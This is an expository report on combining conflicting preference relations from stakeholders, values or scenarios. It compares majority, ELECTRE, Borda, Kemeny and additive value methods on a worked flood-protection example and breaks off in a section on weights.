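# Combining conflicting preference relations from stakeholders, values and scenarios into one

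## The task and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation combines several preference relations over the same set of alternatives into one. Economists and philosophers study it in social choice theory, the theory of collective decisions, where each relation belongs to a person. Decision analysts face it when a client has to weigh cost against safety, or when the better option depends on how the future turns out. The relations usually conflict, and specialists disagree about how to combine them. Some use only the orderings. Others measure how much better one alternative is than another and add up the measurements. A third group asserts only the comparisons that have wide enough support. A fourth holds that the analyst should first settle some questions about the preferences themselves and use the answers to narrow the choice of method.

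Tsoukiàs, in *Aiding to Decide. Concepts and Issues*, describes a professional setting in which a client asks for advice and an analyst uses formal tools to give it. The analyst does not make the decision, and the client may not be about to make one either; she may want to understand her problem or justify a position to someone else. Together they fix a set of alternatives, A, and the analyst collects statements about it, such as that two stakeholders prefer x to y, or that y is better than z under one scenario, meaning one way the future may turn out. To learn whether a consideration matters, the analyst asks the client to imagine two alternatives that differ only in that respect. If the difference would be enough to decide between them, the analyst then works out how the alternatives in A compare in that respect.

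The analyst then has several orderings and needs one. Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023) explain in *What is a decision problem?* that once the preferences are on a single dimension, an optimisation procedure can pick the best alternative in A, rank them all or sort them into classes, depending on what the client wants. Several conflicting relations don't give the procedure a definite objective. Besides aggregation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists negotiation and discussion, in which people move their preferences closer together, as ways to resolve a conflict. An aggregation rule can then deal with any conflict that remains.

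### Preference relations

Bouyssou and Vincke's *Introduction to topics on preference modelling* starts from the question "is x at least as good as y?" The analyst asks it about every ordered pair of alternatives and accepts only yes or no. The preference relation is the set of pairs that get a yes. Respondents may want to answer "I do not know" or "yes, by a lot", but this format doesn't allow either.

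Take two flats, x and y. Each is at least as good as itself, so (x, x) and (y, y) always belong to the relation. That leaves two pairs and four possible cases:

- (x, y) is in the relation and (y, x) is not: the client strictly prefers x.
- (y, x) is in and (x, y) is not: she strictly prefers y.
- Both are in: she is indifferent between the flats.
- Neither is in: the flats are incomparable.

The strict part of a relation consists of its pairs whose reverse is not in the relation, and the symmetric part consists of its remaining pairs.

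Indifference is easy to confuse with incomparability, because in both cases the client has no favourite. A small change to one flat can help tell them apart. If the landlord of x takes ten euros off the rent, an indifferent client should now prefer x, but a client who could not compare the flats, because one is near her work and the other near her parents, may still be unable to choose. *Preference Modelling*, by Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, traces incomparability to missing information, uncertainty, ambiguity and conflict between dimensions. These causes call for different treatment. More research or reflection may fill a gap in preferences that comes from ignorance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes gaps that people could fill in several ways and gaps that they cannot fill at all. An example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of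 the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

A relation is complete if it contains no incomparable pair. Some decisions don't require a complete relation. If there is a third flat, z, and the client prefers x to both y and z, she can lease x without comparing y with z. She does need that comparison to rank all three flats.

A relation is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Most theorists treat this as a requirement of rationality, but real preferences can violate it. In a standard counterexample, a drinker compares 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She can't taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. Transitivity would make her indifferent between the first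 cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

Strict preferences can fail more badly, by running in a circle, which theorists call a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. The cycle arises from the same failure as in the coffee example, this time in her preferences over individual balls. She finds the red ball in box 3 equal to each of the other two red balls, yet she prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2.

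The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if some sum of money is always worth paying for the next swap, whatever swaps she has already made, and a defender of cyclic preferences can deny that. A simpler problem is that an analyst advising her can't recommend any of the three stamps as best, because she strictly prefers another stamp to each one.

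A relation that is both complete and transitive is a weak order, which ranks alternatives from best to worst and allows ties. Every pair of alternatives is comparable, and indifference is transitive. If x is strictly better than y and y ties with z, then x is strictly better than z. Bouyssou and Vincke point out that a weak order is sufficient for choosing from a finite set but not necessary. As long as the strict part of the relation has no cycles, at least one alternative has nothing strictly above it. Approaches therefore differ in how much order they require of the final relation.

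For any weak order on a finite set, one can assign each alternative a number so that x is at least as good as y exactly when x's number is at least as large as y's. Many assignments are possible. If the client ranks the flats x, y, z, then 3, 2, 1 and 100, 99, 0 both work. These numbers are ordinal, which means that they show the order of the alternatives but not the size of the gaps between them.

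### What an aggregation rule takes in and gives out

Here a source is whatever supplies one preference relation. The full list of the sources' relations, one for each source, is a profile. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, if the sources' relations are R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, an aggregation rule F assigns to that profile a single relation

R = F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

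on the same alternatives. The rule comes with a domain, the set of profiles it must be able to handle. Each input in this framework is a weak order. The definition does not require as much of the output, which may be incomplete or may contain a cycle. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who set up the framework, did build the stronger requirement into his own definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) follows the now usual practice of listing it as a separate condition, so that one can ask what happens without it.

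A rule with an unrestricted domain has to return a relation for every possible profile, even though the client has only one. Four alternatives allow 75 different weak orders, so three sources allow 75³, or 421,875, profiles. Arrow's reason for requiring a relation for all of them was that people look for a procedure before they know what the preferences will be. A more practical reason is that an analyst who wants to know whether the recommendation would change if one stakeholder's ranking contained an error has to run the procedure on a profile that nobody submitted.

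Profiles without conflict are easy to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a profile free of conflict if no two sources have opposite strict preferences over any pair. One can then rank x strictly above y whenever at least one source does, and call the pair a tie otherwise. The result contradicts no source's strict preference, and it is a weak order if the inputs are. This construction fails if two sources have opposite strict preferences over even one pair, and the encyclopedia identifies no equally simple replacement that is plausible in every application.

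### Stakeholders, values and scenarios

Colorni and Tsoukiàs distinguish three kinds of sources for preference relations. One is the opinions of stakeholders, as when friends with different tastes plan a holiday together. Another is values, the considerations used to judge the alternatives, which decision analysts usually call criteria or attributes. A developer who compares building designs on cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety has four preference relations over the designs, one for each value, even when deciding alone.

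The third kind is scenarios, which the paper illustrates with its own example. Alice may submit a paper to a very selective conference in a place that is expensive to reach. She can submit and buy the plane ticket now with her own money, submit and wait to buy it, or not submit. If the conference accepts her paper and the department's budget can still cover a later, more expensive ticket, she ranks buying now first, waiting second and not submitting last. If it accepts her paper but the later price exceeds the budget, waiting drops to last, because she will have done the work and cannot go. If it rejects her paper, not submitting comes first and buying now comes last, since nobody will reimburse her. Alice therefore has three conflicting rankings, even though she is one person with one set of concerns. The example so far assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

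Colorni and Tsoukiàs hold that the three kinds technically pose the same problem, which is to construct one binary relation on A from a set of binary relations on A. They picture the possibilities as a cube with an axis each for values, opinions and scenarios. At each corner, each of the three is either still multiple or reduced to one. Aggregation moves along the edges, reducing one dimension at a time, until it reaches the corner where a single relation is left.

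Suppose that three stakeholders each compare the alternatives on two values under two scenarios, which gives twelve relations. Merging the scenarios for each stakeholder and each value leaves six. Merging the values then leaves three, one for each stakeholder, and merging the stakeholders leaves one. The analyst could equally start with the stakeholders and finish with the scenarios, though Colorni and Tsoukiàs remark that the order can affect the result. When preferences in one dimension depend on another, the analyst may have to merge two dimensions in a single step. The cube is also a simplification because one source can combine several others. For example, a safety ranking may itself summarize what several experts think.

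### A table of four alternatives and three sources

This report uses one small case to compare the rules. The case has four alternatives (a, b, c and d), three sources, and a score for each alternative under each source.

| | a | b | c | d | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 40 | a, b, d, c |
| Source 2 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 60 | b, d, c, a |
| Source 3 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 | c, a, b, d |

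Suppose the alternatives are four plans for protecting a riverside town from floods. The sources could be three stakeholders (farmers, shopkeepers and the town's insurer), three values (such as cost, safety and the look of the riverbank) or three scenarios (the river rises slowly, moderately or fast). The table is the same in all three cases, but it is less obvious whether an analyst should treat it the same way.

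The meaning of the scores is also open to dispute. Under source 1, a stands 10 points above b, and b stands 50 points above d. If the scores carry only an order, the sizes of those gaps mean nothing, and 4, 3, 2, 1 would give the same information as 100, 90, 40, 0. If the gaps are meaningful, a and b are close under source 1 and d is far behind. Comparing gaps between rows, such as a's 10-point lead over b under source 1 and b's 100-point lead over a under source 2, requires the further assumption that a point is worth the same in both rows. Each row runs from 0 to 100, but that may only reflect a convention of giving the worst alternative 0 and the best 100. Whether gaps are meaningful and whether they can be compared between rows are two of the five checks that Colorni and Tsoukiàs want an analyst to make before choosing a rule.

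The orderings alone settle one comparison. All three sources place b above d, so b dominates d, meaning that b is at least as good for every source and strictly better for at least one. The sources agree on no other pair. Source 1 ranks a first and source 2 ranks it last, so they conflict over a and each of the other three alternatives. Source 3 ranks c first, while source 2 ranks both b and d above c, so these two sources conflict over c and each of b and d. If the client wants only the best plan, she can drop d because b dominates it, but the sources conflict on every pair among a, b and c.

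## The view that orderings are enough

On this view, an analyst needs only each source's order, shown in the last column of the flood-plan table, and can ignore the scores.

### The case for ignoring the scores

An analyst can check whether a stakeholder prefers plan a to plan b by offering her the choice and seeing which one she takes. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, points out that nobody knows a comparable test for how strongly she prefers it. Economists can offer her lotteries over the alternatives and derive numbers from the ones she accepts. But those numbers describe her attitude to risk, and Maskin doubts that this should count when the alternatives themselves involve no risk.

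Scores also give stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they score two alternatives, a and b, from 0 to 100, and the higher total wins. A stakeholder who slightly prefers a does best by giving a 100 and b 0, whereas under a majority vote she gains nothing by misreporting her order. With three or more alternatives, she can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking too, so the advantage of orderings is smaller than this example suggests.

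People may rate things unreliably even when they have no reason to exaggerate. *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026) lists some of the ways this can happen. Over many trials, people may adjust their internal standard to the items they happen to see, repeat earlier answers to stay consistent, or cluster their answers on a few whole numbers. Asking which of two items has more of some quality avoids these problems. The three psychologists study perception, but an analyst who asks for scores from 0 to 100 has the same reasons to worry.

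A rule that uses only orders also doesn't need a common unit. If source 1 is cost and source 2 is safety, adding their scores requires an exchange rate between euros and accidents. Roy and Bouyssou warn in *Decision-aid* that such rates are hard to set without controversy.

The drawback of using only orderings is that the analyst ignores the gaps between the scores. People who accept this still disagree about how to combine the orderings. The dispute began in eighteenth-century France between the Marquis de Condorcet, who compared alternatives in pairs, and Jean-Charles de Borda, who used each alternative's position in the whole ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election in which their methods pick different winners, with good arguments for each.

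### Comparing alternatives in pairs

Under Condorcet's method, x is at least as good as y if at least as many sources rank x above y as rank y above x. An alternative that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner, and Condorcet held that a group should choose it whenever it exists. The table below shows the results for the flood plans. The last column, which is used later, assumes that sources 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

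| Majority result | Sources in favour | Weight in favour |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1, 3 | 0.65 |
| b over c | 1, 2 | 0.75 |
| c over a | 2, 3 | 0.60 |
| a over d | 1, 3 | 0.65 |
| b over d | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| d over c | 1, 2 | 0.75 |

Plan a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. A second cycle runs through a, d and c, and a third through all four plans. Every plan loses to some other plan, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each source's ranking is transitive, but a different pair of sources forms the majority at each step of the first cycle.

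For two alternatives, majority rule has a strong justification, which May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, supplied. Take any rule that turns the sources' preferences between x and y into a verdict of x, y or a tie. May required three things of it:

- Anonymity: if two sources exchange preferences, the verdict stays the same.
- Neutrality: if x and y exchange places in every source's preference, they exchange places in the verdict.
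- Positive responsiveness: if the verdict is x or a tie, and one source then moves towards x, the verdict is x.

Simple majority is the only rule with all three properties. Suppose that equally many sources favour x and y, and that x and y then trade places in every source's ordering. Neutrality requires the verdict to reverse. But x and y each have as many supporters as before, so anonymity requires the verdict to stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both. If one source then moves towards x, positive responsiveness makes x win, and x keeps winning as more sources move its way. Such moves can produce every profile in which a majority favours x, so x wins in all of them.

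The theorem is less helpful with longer lists of alternatives. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008) observe in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding* that many different rules, including Borda's, agree with simple majority when there are only two alternatives. An analyst therefore can't use May's argument to choose among these rules when there are four.

Anonymity is also questionable when the sources are values, since a client may care more about safety than about the look of the riverbank. Weighted majority allows for this by giving each source a weight and letting x beat y if the sources that prefer x have more total weight than those that prefer y. With three sources and no ties, the weights can change the results only if one source has at least half the total weight. Otherwise, any two sources outweigh the third, as in ordinary majority. A source with more than half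 the weight decides every comparison alone.

The ELECTRE methods, which the French decision analyst Bernard Roy began to publish in 1968, replace the contest between two sides with a fixed threshold. For each ordered pair the analyst calculates a concordance index:

c(x, y) = (total weight of the sources for which x is at least as good as y) ÷ (total weight of all sources)

In ELECTRE I, the earliest version, x outranks y if c(x, y) reaches a threshold s between 0.5 and 1 and no source favours y over x too strongly. The idea is that there are "enough arguments" for calling x at least as good as y, a phrase of Roy's that Bouyssou and Pirlot quote in *A general model of preference aggregation*.

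The outcome depends a good deal on the threshold, even when the sources' rankings and weights stay the same. If strong objections are set aside, the weights in the table support all six results at a threshold of 0.6, including the cycles. At 0.65, c no longer beats a, and a becomes the only unbeaten plan. At 0.7, a no longer beats b or d, so a is incomparable with every other plan, and both a and b are unbeaten. An analyst would have trouble explaining to the client why 0.65 was the right threshold.

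### How strange the result can be

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority can produce any pattern of preference, even though every individual's preferences are transitive. To make x beat y without disturbing any other pair, McGarvey adds two sources. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining alternatives after them in some order. The other ranks the remaining alternatives first, in reverse order, followed by x and then y. The two cancel out on every pair except x and y, where both favour x. Repeating this for each pair produces the desired pattern. Four alternatives make six pairs, so twelve sources are enough, and mathematicians have since found constructions that need fewer.

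The result extends beyond simple majority. Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, proved it for a broad family of rules that treat the alternatives alike and never count support for an alternative against it, provided that no individual has much voting power. Bouyssou (1996), in *Outranking relations*, proved a similar result for ELECTRE I. With suitable criteria, weights and thresholds, the method can produce any relation on a finite set in which every alternative is at least as good as itself. The proof is easy when strong objections are allowed, because they can remove any unwanted pair, but the result also holds without them for every threshold strictly between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the relation is always complete, and at 1, where every source must agree, it is always transitive.

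These proofs need a lot of sources. Bouyssou's version without objections uses m(m − 1) criteria for m alternatives. For ten alternatives that is 90, more than any client would use to judge flood plans. He notes that a more reasonable number will usually be enough, but leaves open how small it can be. The theorems therefore don't imply that a typical study will produce a highly irregular pattern, but they do mean that a procedure for deriving a recommendation can't rely on the relation having any convenient structure.

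### From the pattern to a recommendation

Outranking methods first build the relation ("construction") and then turn it into advice ("exploitation"). Exploitation is trivial if the relation is a weak order, but otherwise the analyst needs a further rule.

A knockout contest, similar to a procedure parliaments use for amendments, can choose a plan that every source ranks below another available plan. Suppose the town compares a with b, then the winner with c, then that winner with d. Plan a beats b, c beats a, and d beats c, so the town chooses d, although all three sources rank it below b. Other orders of comparison produce other winners, so whoever sets the agenda has a great deal of power over the result.

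Alternatively, the analyst can count how many plans each plan beats and subtract the number that beat it. Plans a and b then tie on +1, and c and d tie on −1. If the analyst adds up the margins instead, so that b's unanimous win over d counts for three and a two-to-one win counts for one, the totals are 3 for b, 1 for a, −1 for c and −3 for d, and b wins outright. Both procedures use the same pairwise comparisons, and neither is obviously a misreading of them.

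Roy proposed using the kernel as a shortlist. It is a set of alternatives in which no member outranks another and every alternative outside the set is outranked by at least one member. The flood plans have no kernel under ordinary majority. Each pair has a winner, so a kernel could contain only one plan, which would have to beat the other three, and no plan does. With the weights above and a threshold of 0.65, the kernel consists of a and c. It includes c even though b and d both outrank c, because neither b nor d is in the kernel.

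Bouyssou and Vincke's *Ranking Alternatives on the Basis of Preference Relations* reviews theoretical results that can guide the choice among such techniques. Some have serious defects. For example, Bouyssou and colleagues report that ranking procedures that repeatedly choose alternatives and remove them can lower an alternative's final position after its position under one criterion improves. Requiring a transitive relation from the start is also problematic because it gives some sources an unappealing amount of power, as Bouyssou shows in *On some properties of outranking relations based on a concordance-discordance principle*. This finding is closely related to Arrow's theorem.

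### How often majorities form a cycle

How much this matters depends partly on how often cycles occur. William Gehrlein calculated that an election with 25 voters and 11 candidates has no Condorcet winner about half the time, if every ranking is equally likely. The number of candidates matters much more than the number of voters. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) assembles a table of these probabilities. With three candidates, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls only from 94% for three voters to 91% as the electorate grows without limit. With ten candidates and a very large electorate, it is 51%. A random profile with three voters and four candidates, the size of the flood case, has a Condorcet winner 89% of the time.

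Real voters don't pick rankings at random. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, took surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, turned each respondent's ratings of parties or candidates into an ordering, and looked for a Condorcet winner. Cycles prevented one only in the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, and that case disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey had under-represented. Resampling the respondents 10,000 times for each election hardly changed the results. In four elections they found a cycle among parties or candidates that the Condorcet winner had beaten.

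An analyst will probably meet cycles more often than this, because elections have a structure that decision problems often lack. If voters and candidates all sit on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones, a Condorcet winner must exist, because the middle one of any three candidates is nobody's last choice. But each of the flood plans a, b and c comes last for one source, and there is no reason to expect cost, safety and appearance to line up the way political opinions do. An analyst may also have three or four sources and dozens of alternatives. With three voters and random rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 73% for eight candidates, and it falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

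### Using the whole ranking

Borda's rule can't produce a cycle, because it gives every alternative a number. With four alternatives, each source gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. The flood plans get these totals:

- b: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6
- a: 3 + 0 + 2 = 5
- c: 0 + 1 + 3 = 4
- d: 1 + 2 + 0 = 3

Under Borda's rule, an alternative earns one point each time a source ranks it above another alternative. The rule therefore gives the same order as adding up each alternative's margins in its pairwise contests.

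H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 that four conditions single out points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, up to a change of scale. He treated the rule as a way of choosing a set of best alternatives. Neutrality is May's condition again. Faithfulness requires that, with only one source, the rule choose whatever that source ranks first. Consistency requires that if two separate groups of sources have any best alternatives in common, exactly those alternatives be the best for the groups combined. Cancellation requires all alternatives to tie whenever, for every pair, as many sources favour one alternative as favour the other.

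Cancellation forces the steps to be equal. If one source ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, every pair is balanced, so all three alternatives must tie. If first place earns 2 points, second place t and last place 0, then x and z get 2 each and y gets 2t, so they tie only if t is 1. Bouyssou and colleagues consider cancellation the most questionable of the four conditions. A tie may be the cautious result when every pair is balanced, but it could equally be the cautious result when the majorities form a cycle, and Borda's rule doesn't always give a tie then. Nitzan and Rubinstein obtained a similar result for ranking all the alternatives in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, with monotonicity in place of faithfulness. Their version doesn't require the individual relations to be transitive, so it covers a source whose own preferences contain a cycle.

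John Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the sources' rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. For the flood plans, the rule chooses a, b, d, c. This ranking agrees with source 1 on every pair and disagrees with sources 2 and 3 on three pairs each, for a total of 6. Every other ranking has a total of at least 7.

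The majority results also lead to this answer. No ranking can agree with all six, because they contain cycles, but every cycle includes c over a, so reversing that one result removes them all. Kemeny's rule gives a complete ranking from the pairwise counts alone, and it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. But the work of finding the ranking grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Four alternatives have 24 strict rankings, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

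So the same three orderings make b best under Borda's rule and a best under Kemeny's, while majority alone leaves every plan beaten.

### The argument between the two camps

Supporters of pairwise comparison object that Borda's rule makes the choice between two alternatives depend on what else is on the list. Removing the dominated plan d shows this effect. The three orders become a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. With points of 2, 1 and 0, each plan gets 3, so b no longer leads. Its lead came entirely from d, because all three sources rank b above d, while two rank a above it and only one ranks c above it.

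Adding an alternative can do more damage. Suppose that someone who favours plan a submits a slightly worse version of it, which every source ranks directly below a. There are now five plans, scored from 4 points down to 0. Plan a gets 8 points and plan b gets 7, so a plan that nobody would choose has changed the winner. Bouyssou and colleagues regard this kind of dependence as more serious in decision aiding than in elections, because the analyst and the client build the list of alternatives themselves and often revise it.

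The majority result between a and b is the same in all these cases. But it isn't a recommendation on its own, and dependence on the other alternatives tends to return in the exploitation step. Counting wins minus losses puts a and b ahead of c when d is on the list, but leaves all three level when it isn't. Kemeny's rule has the same problem. Without d, three rankings tie with four disagreements each, and each starts with a different plan. With d back and the inferior copy of a added, the rule gives two rankings, one starting with a and the other with c. By Arrow's theorem, no method can always rank the alternatives, as Borda's does, and keep each comparison independent of the other alternatives, as majority does, without giving up something else that most people want.

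Supporters of Borda's rule also object to Condorcet's. Bouyssou and colleagues describe an election with 100 voters and 26 candidates, a to z. Of the voters, 51 rank the candidates in alphabetical order. The other 49 put z first, then b, c and so on, with a last. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating every other candidate by 51 votes to 49, although almost half the voters think a is the worst candidate. Every voter ranks b second, and Borda's rule gives b 2,400 points and a 1,275. Electing b seems a sensible compromise, but the result again depends on which candidates stand. If the 23 candidates from c to y withdraw, a wins with 102 points to b's 100.

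A subtler complaint is that adding sources that ought to cancel out can change the Condorcet winner. Suppose that two sources rank three alternatives b, a, c and one ranks them a, b, c. Then b is the Condorcet winner. Suppose we then add six sources, two with each of the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. These six treat the alternatives symmetrically, so they seem to give no reason to prefer any one of them. Yet with all nine sources, a beats both b and c by five to four. Under Borda's rule, the six added sources give each alternative the same number of points, and b still wins.

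Kemeny's rule switches to a in this example, but it does satisfy a form of consistency. If two groups of sources produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. This condition doesn't apply here because the first three sources produce b, a, c, while the six newcomers produce a three-way tie between their own orders, none of which is b, a, c. Together with neutrality and the Condorcet principle, this form of consistency essentially singles out Kemeny's rule. Whether the example counts against the rule therefore depends on whether the combined group should have to follow two groups that agree only on a winner, or just those that agree on a whole ranking.

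Maskin defends Borda by arguing that although orderings leave out strength of preference, the position of other alternatives gives some evidence of it. To an observer who knows nothing about x, y and z, any assignment of three levels of satisfaction to them is equally likely. If a person ranks z between x and y, then x and y occupy the highest and lowest levels, which are further apart than the neighbouring levels they occupy when z comes first or last. On average, then, a preference for x over y is stronger when z lies between them, and Maskin would relax Arrow's independence condition to let a rule take account of that.

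For the flood plans, the hint is partly right. Source 2 puts b three places above a and scores them 100 points apart, while source 1 puts a one place above b with a gap of 10 points. But source 3 also puts a one place above b, with a gap of 50 points, and Borda's rule treats these two one-place differences as equal.

Maskin's assumption is also harder to accept when the analyst knows where the alternatives came from. The inferior copy of a falls between a and b for sources 1 and 3, so each one-step preference for a becomes a two-step preference, while source 2's preference for b stays at three steps. As a result, a overtakes b even though nobody's feelings about either plan have changed. If strength of preference should decide the matter, counting the alternatives in between is a poor way to measure it, and the analyst has reason to ask the sources about it directly.

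## The view that preferences should be measured and added

If the flood-plan scores can be taken at face value, an analyst can add them up. Plan b gets 90 + 100 + 10 = 200, a gets 160, c gets 130 and d gets 100.

### The case for adding

Totals are numbers, so they always give a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. They also reflect the size of each gap, so source 2's 100-point preference for b outweighs the combined 60 points by which sources 1 and 3 prefer a. As long as the existing scores stay the same, the comparison of a and b doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The inferior copy of a that changed Borda's winner would get a total slightly below a's, and b would still lead.

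The client can also see what the recommendation depends on. Suppose she suspects that source 2 has too much influence. If one of its points is worth w points from either of the other sources, a still totals 160 and b totals 100 + 100w, so b stays ahead unless w falls below 0.6. She can then consider whether a weight that low is plausible. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, treats this kind of sensitivity analysis as an essential part of the work because he thinks conflicting objectives have no "right answer" to calculate.

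The method can be used on large problems. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes a study for the US Air Force that used it to compare 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes.

Adding the flood-plan scores assumes, as noted with the table, that gaps within a row are meaningful and that a point is worth the same in every row. It also assumes that a plan's score under one source contributes the same amount whatever its scores under the others, and that a large enough gain under one source can make up for a loss under another.

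### What conjoint measurement shows

Write an alternative as a list of its levels on n attributes, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For a flood plan, x₁ might be its cost and x₂ the number of homes it protects. The additive value model gives each attribute a function that turns levels into numbers, and adds the results:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

The model fits a client's preferences if the client considers x at least as good as y exactly when V(x) is at least as large as V(y).

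Morton bases the functions on strength of preference. On a hot day he may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefer either to no iced drink, and the scores should reflect that. Like Maskin, he accepts that an observer can't see these strengths. Conjoint measurement, which economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s, avoids this difficulty by deriving the scores from ordinary comparisons between whole alternatives.

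Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, compare measuring preferences to measuring length. To measure a rod, one lays copies of a standard rod end to end beside it and counts them. An analyst can't lay satisfactions end to end, but can take a fixed improvement on one attribute as the standard and look for improvements on another that exactly compensate for it.

This works only if the client's overall preferences have the right structure. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, give a theorem for the case in which at least three attributes matter. An additive model exists if the preferences meet these conditions:

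- Weak order: the preferences form one over all combinations of levels, not just over the real alternatives.
- Independence: if two alternatives have the same level on some attribute, changing both to another common level doesn't affect which is better.
- The Archimedean condition: no difference on an attribute is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps will eventually cover it.
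- Restricted solvability: if one level of an attribute would make an alternative better than x and another would make it worse, some level makes it exactly as good as x.

An additive model requires the first three. The fourth isn't necessary, but it guarantees that the analyst can find the exact matches the method relies on.

With only two attributes, the theorem also needs the Thomsen condition. If the client is indifferent between (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), and between (y₁, z₂) and (z₁, x₂), then she must also be indifferent between (x₁, z₂) and (z₁, y₂). In an additive model, each of the first two indifferences is an equation between sums. Adding the equations cancels the terms for y₁ and x₂, leaving v₁(x₁) + v₂(z₂) = v₁(z₁) + v₂(y₂).

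All these conditions apply to the overall preference, which the analyst is trying to construct, so the theorem doesn't show how to combine three given rankings. It does show that if the client's overall preference has this structure, a limited number of judgements about trade-offs will determine the rest. Those judgements usually involve imaginary alternatives, because four real plans are too few to provide exact matches.

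The theorem also determines how freely the analyst can choose the numbers. She may add a different constant to each function, but if she multiplies one by a positive number, she has to multiply the others by the same number. The functions therefore have a common unit, but she can choose each origin freely. For example, adding 500 to all of source 1's scores raises every total by 500, so the ranking stays the same. Doubling the whole table doesn't change the ranking either. But if she halves only source 2's scores, a gets 160 and b gets 150, so a becomes the best plan.

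This uniqueness applies only if she insists on adding. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of V turns the sum into a product, which ranks the alternatives the same way. So even if an additive model fits someone's preferences, its gaps may not measure how strongly she feels.

### Building the functions by asking questions

Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate the method with a student, Thierry, who has little money but loves sports cars. He cares about five attributes of a car, including price and acceleration, and he measures acceleration in seconds. The analyst holds the other three attributes fixed.

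1. She takes the difference between paying €16,500 and paying €17,500 as one unit of value.
2. She describes a car that costs €16,500 and takes 29.5 seconds, and asks how fast a €17,500 car would have to be for Thierry to like it equally. Suppose he says 29.2 seconds. The two cars then have equal totals, so going from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds must be worth one unit.
3. She repeats the question with 29.2 seconds for the cheaper car, and he says 28.9. Starting from 28.9, he says 28.7. Similar questions about slower cars give 30 and 31 seconds.
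4. She then reverses the roles, using the step from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds to measure prices. She asks what price would make a 29.5-second car as attractive as a 29.2-second car costing €16,500. Suppose he says €15,000. The drop from €16,500 to €15,000 is then also worth one unit.

Since the origins are free, she can give 31 seconds a value of 0. The other times then have these values:

| Seconds | 31 | 30 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
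|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Thierry cares as much about the difference between 28.9 and 28.7 seconds as about the difference between 31 and 30. Prices of €17,500, €16,500 and €15,000 have values of 0, 1 and 2.

The analyst can now predict answers that the decision-maker hasn't given. A €15,000 car that takes 28.9 seconds scores 2 + 4 = 6, and a €16,500 car that takes 28.7 seconds scores 1 + 5 = 6, so he should be indifferent between them. If he clearly prefers one, either he made a mistake earlier or the additive model doesn't fit his preferences.

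The drawback is that five attributes require dozens of careful answers, and Bouyssou and colleagues report that analysts seldom use the full method. Analysts more often ask a client to rate the levels of each attribute directly, or to say which level is halfway in value between two others.

Smith and Dyer show how these shortcuts can go wrong. Suppose someone values a life by multiplying its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the square root of its length in years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive model fits her preferences. If the analyst asks what quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6. But her answers to indifference questions put the halfway point at about 0.45. She would give up 40 years of a 50-year life to raise its quality from 0.2 to 0.45 or from 0.45 to 1, the same number in either case. An analyst who puts the midpoint at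 0.6 and adds up the scores may rank some lives in the wrong order.

An analyst who rates each attribute separately therefore has to assume independence, and also that the client's strengths of preference are meaningful and add up across attributes. Smith and Dyer find that published applications often don't mention this second assumption.

### What a weight means

Analysts often write the same model with weights:

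V(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + … + kₙvₙ(xₙ)

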